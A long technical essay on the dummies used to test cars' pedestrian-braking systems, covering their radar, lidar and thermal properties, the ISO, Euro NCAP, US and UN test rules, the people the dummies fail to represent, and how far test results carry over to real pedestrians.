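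The method is partly circular, because the engineers judged whether a dummy resembled a person by whether the cars' systems responded to it as they would to a person. A detector that relies mainly on an upright outline with the legs apart will respond to any figure with that outline, including many statues. Good marks therefore show that a dummy can trigger systems like those in the 16 vehicles, which is the minimum a test needs, but not that it resembles a person in ways that those systems ignored and later ones may use.

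### Radar reflectors

Measurements on people don't depend on any detector, so they avoid the circularity. For radar, however, the published averages for a person ran from −8 to +4.8 dBsm, a factor of about 19, and Lemmen and colleagues found some of them contradictory. In August 2012, researchers therefore measured people and dummies at the Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy. Each stood on a turntable 3.4 metres from the antennas and turned through a full circle. To see what clothing did, they measured two people in three outfits. The averages over all angles, in dBsm, were:

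| Clothing | Person 1, 23–28 GHz | Person 2, 23–28 GHz | Person 1, 76–81 GHz | Person 2, 76–81 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cotton | −4.0 | −5.2 | −6.1 | −6.9 |
| thin raincoat | −4.0 | −4.8 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| thick raincoat | −4.1 | −4.6 | −3.5 | −4.8 |

Lemmen and colleagues averaged the six values for each band and recommended the averages as targets for the adult dummy. The targets were −4.5 dBsm (about 0.35 square metres) for the lower band and −5.5 dBsm (about 0.28 square metres) for the higher band. They did not specify how much variation to permit, and they had no values for children.

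Four of the six values in each average come from people in plastic-coated raincoats. In cotton alone, the two people averaged −6.5 dBsm in the higher band, so a dummy that meets the target in a shirt and jeans reflects about 26% more than they did in similar clothes. The difference is small compared with the effect of turning round, but it makes the dummy slightly easier for radar to detect than the people it represents. Two people are also a very small sample for a figure meant to represent everyone.

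Very different objects can have the same average radar echo, so the average alone doesn't determine how to build the dummy. Radar engineers often test with a small metal corner, which returns a strong, steady echo from one spot. That echo could match a person's average, but it would contain nothing that resembles moving arms and legs. Lemmen and colleagues compared two ways of spreading the reflection over a dummy of hard foam. One dummy had small pieces of reflective aluminium tape. Its echo fluctuated more than a person's as it turned, so a car might lose it from one moment to the next. The other wore a jumpsuit of fabric and aluminium that reflected from its whole surface, and its echoes followed much the same pattern as a person's.

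The groups therefore recommended a reflective surface over the whole body. Full coverage also helps at close range, where a radar beam may cover only part of the dummy and miss a single reflector at the feet. Volvo's hidden panel had both weaknesses.

### The standards and the dummies on sale

ISO 19206-2, *Road vehicles* (2018), is the international standard for pedestrian dummies. ISO confirmed in 2024 that this edition is still current, and a revision registered that October is in development. The American counterpart is J3116, *Active Safety Pedestrian Test Mannequin Recommendation* (2023), which SAE International, an engineers' association, issued in 2017 and reaffirmed in January 2023. Both cover one adult and one child dummy, but J3116 applies only to cameras, lidar and radar between 76 and 78 GHz, while the ISO standard also covers radar at 24 GHz and up to 81 GHz.

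ISO kept the two body types, a median man who walks and a child of six or seven who runs. A dummy should cause no more than cosmetic damage to a car that hits it at 60 km/h, and the test team should be able to repair the dummy on the spot with hand tools. It has to work between −5 and 40 °C. The manufacturer must supply a certificate listing the sensor types the dummy conforms to, and the dummy only has to meet the requirements for those sensors. It can therefore comply with the standard without being realistic for every sensor on a particular car.

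Several companies make dummies to Euro NCAP's specification. The table compares three pairs, using the makers' data sheets: 4activeSystems' *4activePA*, MESSRING's *Euro NCAP Pedestrian Targets* (2024) and AB Dynamics' *Soft Pedestrian 360* (2026).

| | 4activeSystems | MESSRING | AB Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult: height | 1,800 mm | 1,820 mm | 1,800 mm |
| adult: shoulder width | 500 mm | 525 mm | 500 mm |
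| adult: weight | under 7 kg | 6.3 kg | 8 kg with all joints |
| child: height | 1,154 mm | 1,120 mm | 1,154 mm |
| child: shoulder width | 298 mm | 280 mm | 308 mm |
| child: weight | under 4 kg | 3.0 kg | 2.6 kg |
| highest collision speed | 60 km/h | 60 km/h | 60 km/h |

The weights are the least human thing about these figures. A car that strikes a body of mass *m* and carries it along at speed *v* gives it an energy of

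$$E = \frac{1}{2}mv^2$$

At 60 km/h, this energy is about 970 joules for a 7-kilogram dummy and about 11,000 for an 80-kilogram man. Lemmen and colleagues advised that each part of the dummy weigh no more than 5 kilograms and be covered in soft foam. Besides the cost of repairs, they were worried that a hard knock could push the car's sensors out of alignment and affect every later run.

### Legs, joints and the platform

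Lemmen and colleagues expected the earliest official tests to use dummies with rigid legs, because moving legs were hard to build in a repeatable way. But a 2015 edition of Euro NCAP's *AEB VRU Test Protocol* already required legs that move like a pedestrian's, although it put off exact limits for leg motion and radar echo until independent measuring tools were available. In CLEPA's *Auto industry develops articulated pedestrian dummy* (2016), the European associations of carmakers and parts suppliers presented a dummy they had developed with makers of test equipment. The two-year project had more than 18 members, according to 4activeSystems' *4activePA-child*. The main improvement was two moving legs, according to Automotive Testing Technology International, and the developers intended to publish the specification.

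The leg motion has to match the speed at which the dummy travels. To keep the foot on the ground still, as in a real step, a dummy's leg has to swing backwards from the hip as fast as the platform carries the hip forwards. Lemmen and colleagues give a hip height of about 0.92 metres for the adult. At 5 km/h, or 1.39 metres per second, a straight leg of that length must swing back at

$$\omega = \frac{v}{L} = \frac{1.39}{0.92} \approx 1.5\ \text{radians per second}$$

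or about 86 degrees per second. If the legs kept this rhythm on a platform that moves at 8 km/h, the foot that should be standing still would slide along at 3 km/h, and a radar would measure speeds that no normal walk produces. MESSRING's adult therefore has settings for 3, 5 and 8 km/h, and its child has one for 5 km/h. A motion sensor in the dummy starts the legs when the platform sets off.

ISO does not allow the dummy to appear to levitate, move its legs without moving forward, or lean unnaturally for its speed. The spread of its micro-Doppler must also be comparable to a real pedestrian's. Arm movement is optional because real people don't always swing their arms. Keeping the arms still does remove part of the signal, though, since both the arms and legs of the man Deep and colleagues recorded produced fast echoes. 4activeSystems sells synchronised arm and head movement as an extra,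 and AB Dynamics offers joints at the shoulders and neck as well as the hips and knees.

Some of a dummy's parts have no human counterpart. *Pedestrian Test Mannequin Radar Cross-section Repeatability Evaluation* (Rossman, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American road-safety agency NHTSA, describes two dummies made by 4activeSystems. The legs swing at the hips, powered by batteries in the lower back. Cords from the adult dummy's neck to magnetic couplings below keep it steady, and adjustable shrouds around the feet hide the gap between the shoes and the ground.

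The dummy usually stands on a low, flat platform on wheels. In 2012 such platforms were about 9 centimetres high, which made the dummy that much taller unless its builders shortened it. Current platforms have to be very strong. 4activeSystems' *4activeFB-small* (2023) lists one that a fully loaded 40-tonne lorry can drive over and that has a very low radar cross-section. Alternatively, the dummy can hang from a portal, which is a frame over the lane. The portal can pull the dummy away just before impact, but the engineers must then calculate the impact speed instead of measuring it.

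A detector could use any of this equipment to tell the dummy from a person. Lemmen and colleagues warned that a camera system might detect the rod or ropes of a portal and classify the figure as non-human. ISO therefore recommends that the visible parts of the carrier be transparent or close to the colour of the road. It also requires measures such as radar-absorbing material where the dummy joins the carrier, to minimise the carrier's radar echo. The shoes should be no more than 25 millimetres above the road. These points matter because the separate specification for platforms, ISO (2025), covers how accurately a platform moves but not how it appears to the car's sensors.

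### Clothing, skin and heat

The official adult and child dummies all wear similar clothes. The 2015 Euro NCAP protocol requires a long-sleeved black shirt and blue trousers, and ISO recommends a black T-shirt and blue jeans. The clothes should hang loosely but not flutter, because fluttering would change the dummy's outline and could add extra movement.

The black shirt is black only to the eye. Under the Euro NCAP protocol, both clothes and "skin" must reflect 40 to 60% of near-infrared light at 850 to 910 nanometres, where many lidars work, and the hair 20 to 60%. Some real black coats reflect far less. For a surface large enough to fill the laser beam, the returned power is proportional to the reflectivity *ρ* and falls with the square of the distance, so the greatest distance at which a lidar can detect it follows

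$$R_{\max} \propto \sqrt{\rho}$$

A lidar that can barely detect a dummy with 50% reflectivity at 100 metres would detect a coat with 10% reflectivity only up to about 45 metres. The limits make tests comparable, but they exclude the people who are hardest for lidar to detect.

The face and hands need a matt, flesh-coloured finish, but the 2015 rules don't require eyes, a nose or a mouth. Their absence probably matters little at braking distances, where the whole head may be only ten pixels tall. Skin tone is more likely to matter. "Flesh-coloured" and ISO's "skin-coloured" don't specify a tone, and a dummy can have only one at a time. The choice makes less difference to lidar, because the pigment in skin absorbs much less near-infrared than visible light. In an ordinary camera image, however, a pale face contrasts more with a black shirt than a dark face does. 4activeSystems offers other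 colours as an option.

The specification that Lemmen and colleagues report called for a skin temperature of 32 ± 2 °C and for the visible parts of the rig to stay within 5 °C of the surrounding air. By 2018, however, ISO had made thermal properties optional and noted that the dummies in common use had no human heat pattern. 4activeSystems offers a heated version of its *4activePA-adult* for night tests with infrared cameras.

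An unheated dummy on a winter night looks like a shop mannequin to a thermal camera. A car that did not brake for cold figures would hit the dummy and fail the test. The lack of heating does some good, because people in thick coats can look cold too, and the test gives carmakers a reason not to let a cold reading cancel braking. However, a carmaker gets no credit in such a test for a thermal camera that helps the car find people.

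### How closely the radar echo matches a person's

The most direct comparisons of dummies with people have used radar. In the 2012 measurements, the Joint Research Centre found that the dummies then available reflected slightly less of the signal on average than the people measured. Abadpour and colleagues reported a close match, but their dummy was built to the size of one volunteer, and no official dummy is built that way.

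*Investigation of the Radar Cross-Section and its Optimization Potential for ADAS Tests* found a moderately strong correlation between dummy and human values. It describes the dummies as a fair substitute at distances from 5 to 15 metres, with larger deviations further away. The correlation is weak support for this because it only shows that the two sets of values rise and fall together. A dummy that always reflected a quarter as much as a person could still correlate perfectly. At 30 mph, the decision to brake has to come well before the last 15 metres, so the car needs to recognise pedestrians at the distances where the dummies were least like them.

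ISO's procedure for checking a dummy's radar echo is to measure the echoes from real people, set upper and lower limits from the results, and verify that the dummy's echo stays within them. The standard states that the echo "should" be comparable to a real pedestrian's, which in ISO standards is a recommendation rather than a requirement. Rossman and colleagues point out that the standard shows its sample limits only as a graph, for a single unspecified radar at 77 GHz. It gives no formula for the limits and no minimum share of readings that must fall within them.

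Rossman and colleagues used those sample limits to check how stable a dummy's echo is. They measured one new adult dummy and one new child dummy, with the legs still. In each of ten sessions, a cart carrying two makes of car radar approached each dummy from four sides, starting 40 metres away and ending at 4. The team took the dummies apart and reassembled them between sessions. Seen from the side, as when a pedestrian crosses the road, the adult dummy stayed within the limits over the whole distance in every session. When it faced the radar, the share inside the limits was above 80% in 19 of 20 measurements and 35% in the other. The child dummy's results varied in every orientation, and its lowest share was 57%.

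Those results come from a procedure that combines readings at three radar heights. With an older procedure that used one height, the adult dummy facing the same radar scored anywhere from 7% to 100%. Readings from metal reflectors of known size stayed steady, so Rossman and colleagues attribute the variation to the dummies. Small differences in assembly are a likely cause, although the team didn't test this. The same model may therefore produce noticeably different echoes in two laboratories, or in one laboratory on two days. A reading outside the sample limits doesn't mean that a dummy breaks the standard. The variation affects tests with a crossing adult least, and tests in which the dummy faces towards or away from the car more.

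### Body sizes and small children

ISO leaves male and female features undefined because a braking system should not rely on a pedestrian's sex. But the adult dummy has the dimensions of a median man, who is taller and broader than a median woman. There is no standard dummy between the child, at about 1.15 metres, and the adult, at 1.80 metres, although most women and nearly all teenagers are between those heights. The two dummies also don't represent very heavy people, people bent over a walking stick, or people in wheelchairs. A detector that works for both dummies probably works for people of intermediate size too, but the same can't be assumed for people whose shapes don't lie between the two.

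ISO's series had no dummy for children under six until *Road vehicles* (2025), or ISO/TS 19206-9, added an infant of 9 to 12 months, 729 millimetres tall when standing, and a two-year-old toddler of 847 millimetres. Both are shorter than one metre, the height below which the Toyota manual warned that the car might not detect a pedestrian. The infant must be able to stand, sit and crawl, and is 342 millimetres high on all fours. The toddler stands, walks or sits. Their joints hold a pose, and powered limbs are optional. ISO based both dummies on American body data, averaged across boys and girls and checked against other sources.

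ISO designed these dummies mainly for parking and other situations at up to 30 km/h, where cars rely heavily on cameras and on ultrasonic sensors, which measure distance with sound. At two metres, the echo from the child dummy must be between 50% and 150% of the echo from a standard pole. ISO recommends leaving the dummy undressed when only ultrasonic sensors are being tested, because some fabrics absorb sound and others reflect it strongly. This makes the results repeatable, but they may not show how well the sensors detect a clothed child.

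To set the radar values for the infant and toddler dummies, ISO recommends measuring older children and scaling the results down. It assumes that the infant and the toddler have the same radar cross-section because they differ so little in size. It also doesn't require the radar and lidar properties to be realistic beyond 10 metres. That range is enough for a car backing out of a driveway at walking pace, but a car travelling at 30 km/h needs about 13 metres to stop on a dry road, according to the formula that Vassilev and colleagues use with a one-second reaction time.

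## What the official tests require and the definition they imply

Cars are tested with pedestrian dummies under one rating scheme and two sets of legal rules. Euro NCAP awards points that buyers can compare. The US standard FMVSS 127 and UN Regulation 152, which the European Union applies to new cars, set minimum requirements. All three use the dummy specifications in the 2018 edition of ISO 19206-2.

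### One run with a walking adult

Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), which took effect in January and was last updated in July, contains five kinds of pedestrian test. In three, an adult walks out from the near side of the road, an adult runs across from the far side, and a child comes out from behind two parked cars. In the other two, an adult walks along the lane ahead of the car and an adult crosses the road the car is turning into.

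Tests with crossing pedestrians carry half of the pedestrian points, and crash records support that weighting. In *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues found that a car driving straight on hit a pedestrian crossing its path in 52 to 69% of the car-to-pedestrian crashes in their German and Swedish data, and in 63 to 82% of the fatal ones.

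In one test, an adult dummy crosses from the near side in daylight while the car travels at 50 km/h. The laboratory times the dummy so that, if the car does not react, it hits the dummy at a chosen point on the car's front. In this run, that point is a quarter of the way across, measured from the near side.

The track is dry and almost level, with no manhole covers or reflective studs near the car's path. There is no rain or fog, the wind is below 10 metres per second, and the car does not drive towards or away from direct sun. The view ahead must not contain any silhouette similar to the dummy's, so a shop mannequin in the background would make the track unsuitable.

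Technicians set the braking system to its middle sensitivity and switch off anything on the car that deploys to protect a pedestrian in a collision. Robots normally steer the car and control its speed. Until the system intervenes, the car must stay within 5 centimetres of its intended path and the dummy must stay within 0.2 km/h of its target speed.

According to Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), a companion document, the dummy's hip starts 4 metres from the path of the car's centre. The dummy reaches 5 km/h over the first metre. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and the dummy accelerates evenly, the dummy reaches the impact point after about 3.3 seconds, so the car is about 45 metres away when the dummy sets off.

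That sounds like plenty of room, but most of those 45 metres pass while the dummy is still at the roadside. If the car can brake at an average of 8 metres per second squared, it needs

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 12\ \text{metres}$$

to stop. At full speed it would cover 12 metres in 0.87 seconds, and in that time the dummy walks 1.2 metres. The car must therefore be braking hard while the dummy's hip is still about 0.75 metres outside its path. The hip enters the path only a third of a second before the planned impact, when a car that hasn't braked is 4.5 metres away. A system that waits until something solid is in its lane will hit the dummy. To pass, it has to predict that a figure beside the lane will keep walking.

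A collision doesn't necessarily cost the car all its credit. Euro NCAP grades crossing tests by impact speed. For a car that starts at 60 km/h, the bands are:

| Speed at impact | Colour | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| no impact | green | 100% |
| up to 10 km/h | yellow | 75% |
| over 10, up to 20 km/h | orange | 50% |
| over 20, up to 30 km/h | brown | 25% |
| over 30 km/h | red | none |

The turning tests are stricter, since any contact with the dummy scores zero. For an adult walking along the lane ahead, some cases require only a warning at least 1.7 seconds before the collision.

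At night, the crossing tests take place under street lamps, with the car's low beams on. The tests with an adult walking along the lane have no street lamps, and the car may use its high beams only if automatic high beams are standard equipment.

### Predictions and spot checks

Speed, impact point and light combine into nearly 300 pedestrian cases, far too many to drive for every new model. The carmaker predicts a colour for each case, with or without simulations to support it. For each of the ten pedestrian scenarios (counting day and night separately), Euro NCAP then picks three cases at random from a standard range and two from a harder, extended range, excluding any that the carmaker predicted would be red. The laboratory therefore drives about 50 pedestrian tests per model, plus repeats.

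If a carmaker claims good results without simulations, it keeps 67% of the claimed score for a scenario when the car meets the prediction in two of the three standard cases, and gets nothing for that scenario when the car meets it in only one. After a failed run, the carmaker can pay for two more, and both must succeed. These rules make exaggerated claims risky. Nobody outside Euro NCAP knows in advance which cases will be drawn, so a car has to handle a range of speeds and impact points, though every case in the draw uses one of the same two dummies.

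The pedestrian tests are worth 10 of the 60 points for frontal collisions. According to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, those 60 are part of the 100 points for crash avoidance, one of four areas that determine a car's star rating. Another 20 are for low-speed collisions, and Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions Protocol* (2026) specifies the same adult and child dummies for those tests.

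### What Euro NCAP varies in 2026

The 2026 rules add small changes to the standard scene, which Euro NCAP calls robustness layers. Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that a good result under idealised conditions doesn't guarantee consistent behaviour in traffic. Robustness layers account for about a tenth of the points in the frontal tests, and the standard range for about four fifths.

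Some layers change how the car or the dummy moves, and the laboratory checks these on the track. For the adult from the near side, it can:

- let a human driver steer and control the speed shortly before the conflict, as in ordinary driving
- make the dummy walk at 8 or 3 km/h instead of 5
- start the dummy a quarter closer to the impact point
- turn the dummy's path by 10 degrees one way or 20 degrees the other

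Euro NCAP selects one of the layers the carmaker has claimed and applies it to the standard runs of that scenario. These changes test whether the software has learned only one particular crossing or can also follow a pedestrian who behaves slightly differently, but not whether it recognises a different pedestrian.

Other layers concern perception: rain and fog, low sun, oncoming headlights, clutter beside the road, and the appearance of the pedestrian. Euro NCAP describes a change in appearance as the same kind of road user with a different colour, accessories or shape. The 2026 rules therefore cover appearance, but the laboratory does not test it; the carmaker submits evidence from real driving instead. Euro NCAP can ask for a track run to check clutter or headlight glare, but the protocol provides no such check for appearance.

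In Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026), the carmaker describes its road tests and recordings. It also provides at least three clips, each three to five seconds long, in which the system classifies pedestrians of varied appearance, and declares that the car's collision-avoidance strategy stays the same under these conditions. The template has spaces for detection and false-positive rates, but a carmaker can omit commercially sensitive figures and offer other evidence. Euro NCAP says that it wants to know whether the carmaker has made reasonable efforts, and that it doesn't use the figures to compare manufacturers.

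The incentive is tiny. Euro NCAP divides the robustness points for each scenario equally among the layers that apply to it:

$$\text{points per layer} = \frac{\text{robustness points}}{\text{number of applicable layers}}$$

The test with an adult crossing from the near side is worth 0.125 robustness points, day and night combined, divided among ten applicable layers, so each layer is worth 0.0125. Across all the pedestrian tests, the appearance layer is worth about 0.11 of the 100 crash-avoidance points, so a carmaker could forgo it entirely with little effect on its score.

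Appearance can be tested on a track. Palao and colleagues report research runs with four vehicles in which laboratories dressed the adult dummy in a high-visibility jacket or a dark dress. In other runs the laboratories kept its legs still, made it jog on the spot, or had two pedestrians cross together. The dummy with still legs was the closest of these to a mannequin on a trolley. Euro NCAP left some of the research variations out of the 2026 rules after weighing feasibility, repeatability and relevance. It is introducing robustness tests in steps up to 2029, partly to keep the number of tests manageable for laboratories. That is a fair reason to begin slowly, although a second set of clothes must be one of the easier variations to repeat.

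In one of the clutter cases, Euro NCAP does add a second human figure, a motionless dummy 2.5 metres from the car's centreline, just before the point where the usual dummy walks across. The car must keep track of the walking dummy despite the motionless one. Other cases use a lamp post, a litter bin, bollards or parked bicycles instead. All of these cases check for missed pedestrians. A car that stops early because it mistakes the motionless dummy for the danger also avoids the walking one, and it loses no points for the mistake.

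### The American and UN rules

In the United States, FMVSS 127 requires cars and other light vehicles to brake automatically for pedestrians at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h. Its dummy tests go up to 65 km/h, by day and in the dark. The scenes resemble Euro NCAP's, with adults crossing from either side, a child emerging from behind parked cars, and an adult walking along the lane. In every test the car must stop or slow without touching the dummy. A car that hits it at 5 km/h fails, whereas Euro NCAP would give it three quarters of the credit.

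In one American test, which has no counterpart in Euro NCAP's frontal tests, an adult dummy stands still in the lane and the car has to stop for it. Physically, the dummy is a mannequin in the road. A detector that reported a pedestrian only when it detected walking legs or a moving body would fail this test, and it should, because people can stand still in the road too.

UN Regulation 152 requires less. Its pedestrian test uses a dummy that crosses at 5 km/h in daylight, and the system must work at least when the car is travelling between 20 and 60 km/h. The car must avoid the dummy at the lower speeds in this range, but at the higher speeds it may hit the dummy if it has slowed to a set maximum speed or below.

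| | Euro NCAP, frontal tests | FMVSS 127 | UN Regulation 152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| status | consumer rating | US law | condition for approval in the EU and elsewhere |
| dummies | ISO adult and child | ISO adult and child | ISO pedestrian target |
| car's speed | 10–60 km/h for braking, up to 80 km/h for warnings | 10–65 km/h | 20–60 km/h |
| light | day and night | day and night | day |
| to pass | credit falls with impact speed; no contact when turning | no contact | no contact at lower speeds, a limit on impact speed at higher ones |

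Commenters on the rule proposed by NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, questioned how well two dummies represent the people who walk along American roads. NHTSA nevertheless kept only the ISO adult and child dummies in its final rule of 2024. The rule still requires braking for everyone on foot, so a system that ignored people of a certain build would violate its wording. But the listed tests measure performance only with the two dummies, so none would reveal the fault.

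Carmakers have to comply with FMVSS 127 from September 2029. In April 2026 an extension was under discussion, so that date may move.

A US proposal of May 2026 would add tests for cars in reverse, with an adult dummy and one that represents a two-year-old. The toddler dummy would be much smaller than the child dummy in Euro NCAP's low-speed tests. It makes particular sense for reversing, since a toddler behind a car can be below the driver's line of sight. The proposal wouldn't change what a car has to recognise when it drives forwards at 50 km/h.

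### The concept a car needs in order to pass

Under the dictionary definition, none of these figures is a pedestrian. A car that detected people perfectly and braked only for them would therefore hit the dummy without braking and get the worst possible test result.

To put it more exactly, let *P* be the set of all people, *D* the dummies and *C* everything that the car's system treats as a pedestrian. Since no dummy is a person, *P* and *D* have no members in common. To pass, the system needs

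$$D \subset C$$

and this says nothing about *P*. Very different concepts satisfy it:

| What the system treats as a pedestrian | Runs with dummies | Behaviour on the road |
|---|---|---|
| people only | fails | protects people and ignores statues |
| people and every human-shaped object | passes | protects people but also responds to statues |
| people and the official dummies, nothing else | passes | protects people and ignores statues |
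| the official dummies only | passes | protects nobody |
| anything upright and about as tall as a person | passes | protects most people and responds to posts |

No real detector matches any of these rows, and the makers of a system that recognised only dummies would notice the problem on their first drive through town. But the table shows that the runs by themselves establish only that a few figures count as pedestrians. They leave almost everything else open, including whether people do. The connection between the dummies and people comes from the engineers who matched the dummy's outline, reflectivity and leg motion to human measurements.

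UN Regulation 152 requires a pedestrian target that represents the human attributes relevant to the sensors of the system under test. If a car has only a camera, the target has to look like a person to the camera. In effect, a pedestrian in the tests is anything that produces a person-like signal on a collision course. The tests certify the car's response to that signal, which on the road usually comes from a person.

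Carmakers could object that a car doesn't have to classify the dummy as a pedestrian. If it brakes for any solid object in its path, as Salay and Czarnecki would prefer, it might pass the test even if its pedestrian detector recognised only real people. This works for the dummy standing in the lane but is harder for the crossing adult, because the car has to start braking while that dummy is still outside its path. Software can track an unknown object and predict its path from its speed, but then it would also brake for a rolling bin or a low-flying pigeon unless some rule excluded them. The pedestrian class therefore most needs to include dummies when the system uses it to predict movement or to confirm that braking is justified. SMIRK, for example, brakes only after its detector has recognised a pedestrian.

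Euro NCAP partly makes up for testing with dummies by asking for field evidence that the system can "detect and classify" road users in real traffic. A system that recognised only dummies could not meet this requirement. The assessment therefore includes real people, but in recordings that the carmaker selects.

The dummies also leave many kinds of people out. The table covers the frontal pedestrian tests in all three sets of rules.

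| | Fixed | Varied on the track | Never presented on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| age | an adult and a child of six or seven | which of the two appears | toddlers, teenagers, old people |
| build | a median man, an average child | nothing | very heavy people, short adults |
| posture and movement | upright, usually with a walking or running motion | speed, starting point and heading; a standing adult in the US | people who sit, crouch, lie down or bend over a stick |
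| clothing | dark top, blue trousers | nothing | long coats, skirts, high-visibility jackets, costumes |
| skin tone | one skin-coloured finish | nothing | a comparison between light and dark skin |
| wheelchair | no wheelchair | nothing | all wheelchair users |

Almost everything in the third column concerns how the dummy moves. The properties that make one person look different from another stay the same from run to run. This suits a laboratory, which wants differences in the results to come from the cars. But a detector can then pass every test run and still perform much worse for one group of people than for another.

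The tests omit sizes between the two dummies, which probably matters little. They also omit wheelchair users, which is more serious because a wheelchair user's outline has no standing legs and the body moves without a step. The tests give no reason to think that a good result carries over to wheelchair users. Euro NCAP does test cyclists with a separate dummy on a bicycle, so dummy makers can evidently handle a figure on wheels.

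### Tests for needless braking

To show what does not count as a pedestrian, a test would need an object that looks like one but that the car should not brake for. The official rules include checks for needless braking, but whether those checks help define a pedestrian depends on which objects they use.

FMVSS 127 has two such tests. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches. In the other, it drives between two parked cars at the same speed. In both, the system must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 metres per second squared) to the driver's own braking. The plate test checks for the radar problem in Tesla's soda can example. The parked-car test checks whether the system can distinguish a vehicle beside its path from one in it. Neither test uses anything shaped like a person.

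The limit is also rather generous, since a car could brake over the steel plate almost as hard as the self-driving bus did in Gothenburg and still pass.

UN Regulation 152 requires carmakers to design the system so that it avoids braking when there is no risk of an imminent collision, and to demonstrate this to the authority that approves the car. Because the criterion is collision risk, it doesn't distinguish a mannequin from a person. The car should not brake for either one standing still on the pavement, but a collision is imminent if either is in the lane.

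In its field data, Euro NCAP similarly defines a false positive as braking for an object that doesn't exist or for a real object outside the car's path. A statue in the lane is a real object in the path, so braking for it is not a false positive. Braking for a statue on the pavement is a false positive, as is braking for a person standing in the same spot. A shadow that the detector mistakes for a person counts as a non-existent object. The definition therefore doesn't require the car to determine whether a figure is alive.

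The definition implied by the official tests conflicts with the way developers score their detectors. Where annotators have left mannequins as background, detecting one counts as a false positive. In the Euro NCAP evidence, the same detection is not penalised unless the car brakes for a figure outside its path. A developer who wants good official results therefore has no reason to follow the stricter rule of treating mannequins as background.

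Euro NCAP's head-on tests with an oncoming car also provide for what it calls true negative scenarios, in which the correct response is to do nothing. If a car travelling at 40 km/h or more reduces its speed by over 35 km/h in the head-on tests, the carmaker must submit a dossier showing that the system rarely brakes needlessly, and Euro NCAP may check this on the track. The same reasoning would apply to pedestrian braking, where a system that brakes readily also gains points, but the protocol doesn't require a dossier there.

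In these checks, a car must avoid every dummy in its path, and a dummy beside the path only tests whether the car judges position correctly. Because no check requires the car to drive on when a human-shaped object is where it would have to brake for a person, official tests give developers no reason to teach a detector to tell a mannequin from a person. They give some reason not to, since a detector that learned the difference too well might not count the test dummy as a person.

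Developers still have other reasons to avoid needless braking, since drivers complain about it and recalls are expensive. Petersson and colleagues also call for carefully evaluating needless against correct braking as tests become more realistic. These pressures discourage needless sudden stops of every kind, and human-shaped objects probably cause only a small share of them. A developer can satisfy most drivers with a system that judges positions and paths accurately, without dealing with mannequins specifically.

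### Why regulators still use dummies

Collision tests use dummies because using people would be too dangerous. Euro NCAP assessed roughly 120 vehicles in 2025. If laboratories ran 50 pedestrian tests on each of 120 models, and the cars failed to brake in only 1% of those 6,000 runs, they would hit 60 people. A stuntman could jump clear in some runs, but then the test would not show whether the car would have stopped.

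People also can't repeat a movement closely enough. Euro NCAP allows a crossing dummy to deviate by only 5 centimetres sideways and 0.2 km/h in speed. If the impact is planned for a quarter of the way across the car's front, a person who arrived a third of a second late would still be at the edge of the car's path. Two cars could then get different results because one volunteer hesitated. A rating that compares cars has to exclude this variation, and so does a legal test that a carmaker may challenge.

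It is also unfair to expect a minimum standard to define a whole class. An eyesight test for drivers may consist of reading a number plate at a set distance. The plate is a convenient sample of the many things a driver has to see, and someone who can't read it probably can't see a child at the same distance either. The dummy is likewise a sample of the people a car has to detect. A car that doesn't brake for a well-made dummy in good light, on an empty track, shouldn't be trusted with people, however "pedestrian" is defined.

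The comparison holds better for failures than for passes, because a detector can learn the features of two standard dummies, whereas learner drivers can't train their eyes to read only number plates. The defence therefore justifies using the dummy as a minimum, but not keeping its appearance the same in every run. Dummies with different clothes or another skin tone, a seated figure in a wheelchair and a stooped adult would all be just as suitable for a car to hit. Laboratories could specify each of them exactly and draw one at random, as Euro NCAP already does with speeds and headings.

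Adding a human-shaped object for which braking is wrong would be riskier. If that object were the test dummy, a car would lose points in one test for braking that another test requires. If it were a mannequin, carmakers would gain points by rejecting figures that stand stiffly with their legs together, and detectors already miss people in that pose more often than people in other poses. The result would probably be slightly less needless braking near clothes shops and more danger to people waiting at the kerb. In this respect, it is fortunate that the official tests don't reward rejecting mannequins.

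Regulators could still test for needless braking safely by using figures that a car can rule out as pedestrians from geometry alone. A life-size photograph on the side of a parked bus is flat, and a poster high on a wall doesn't touch the ground, so a car that brakes hard for either has made a mistake it could have avoided without telling plastic from skin. For figures that stand on the pavement, a laboratory could drive the car past a mannequin and then past a volunteer in the same place, both well outside the car's path, and require it not to brake hard for either. This would penalise needless stops without giving developers a reason to stop treating the mannequin as a possible person.

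## Whether results on dummies carry over to people

Suppose a car approaches the standard adult dummy 60 times and never hits it. If the car's true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of 60 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>60</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible:

$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%$$

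With 95% confidence, then, the car hits this dummy in fewer than about one run in 20 at the speeds and in the light and weather of the test. At the same confidence level, only five clean runs would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

Test runs are probably not independent, because those on the same evening share one dummy, one sensor calibration and one stretch of asphalt. A set-up that happens to be favourable can therefore improve the results of all 60 runs.

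For people in general, the 60 runs are far weaker evidence, because every run used the same figure. Survey researchers have a similar problem when they interview several members of one household, and they correct for it with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of runs, *m* the number of runs per figure, and *ρ* measures how closely results with the same figure resemble each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If *ρ* is 0.5, which is a guess, 60 runs with one dummy are worth about as much as two runs with two different figures. With a different figure in each run, all 60 would count in full. Even this estimate is too high for the dummy, because the formula assumes that figures are drawn at random from the people who walk along roads, and ISO deliberately chose a median man.

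A serious weakness can stay hidden in such a test. Suppose nine in ten people look roughly like the dummy, and a detector misses 1% of them and 60% of everyone else. It then misses 6.9% of people overall. If it also misses the dummy 1% of the time, it has a 55% chance of detecting it in all 60 runs.

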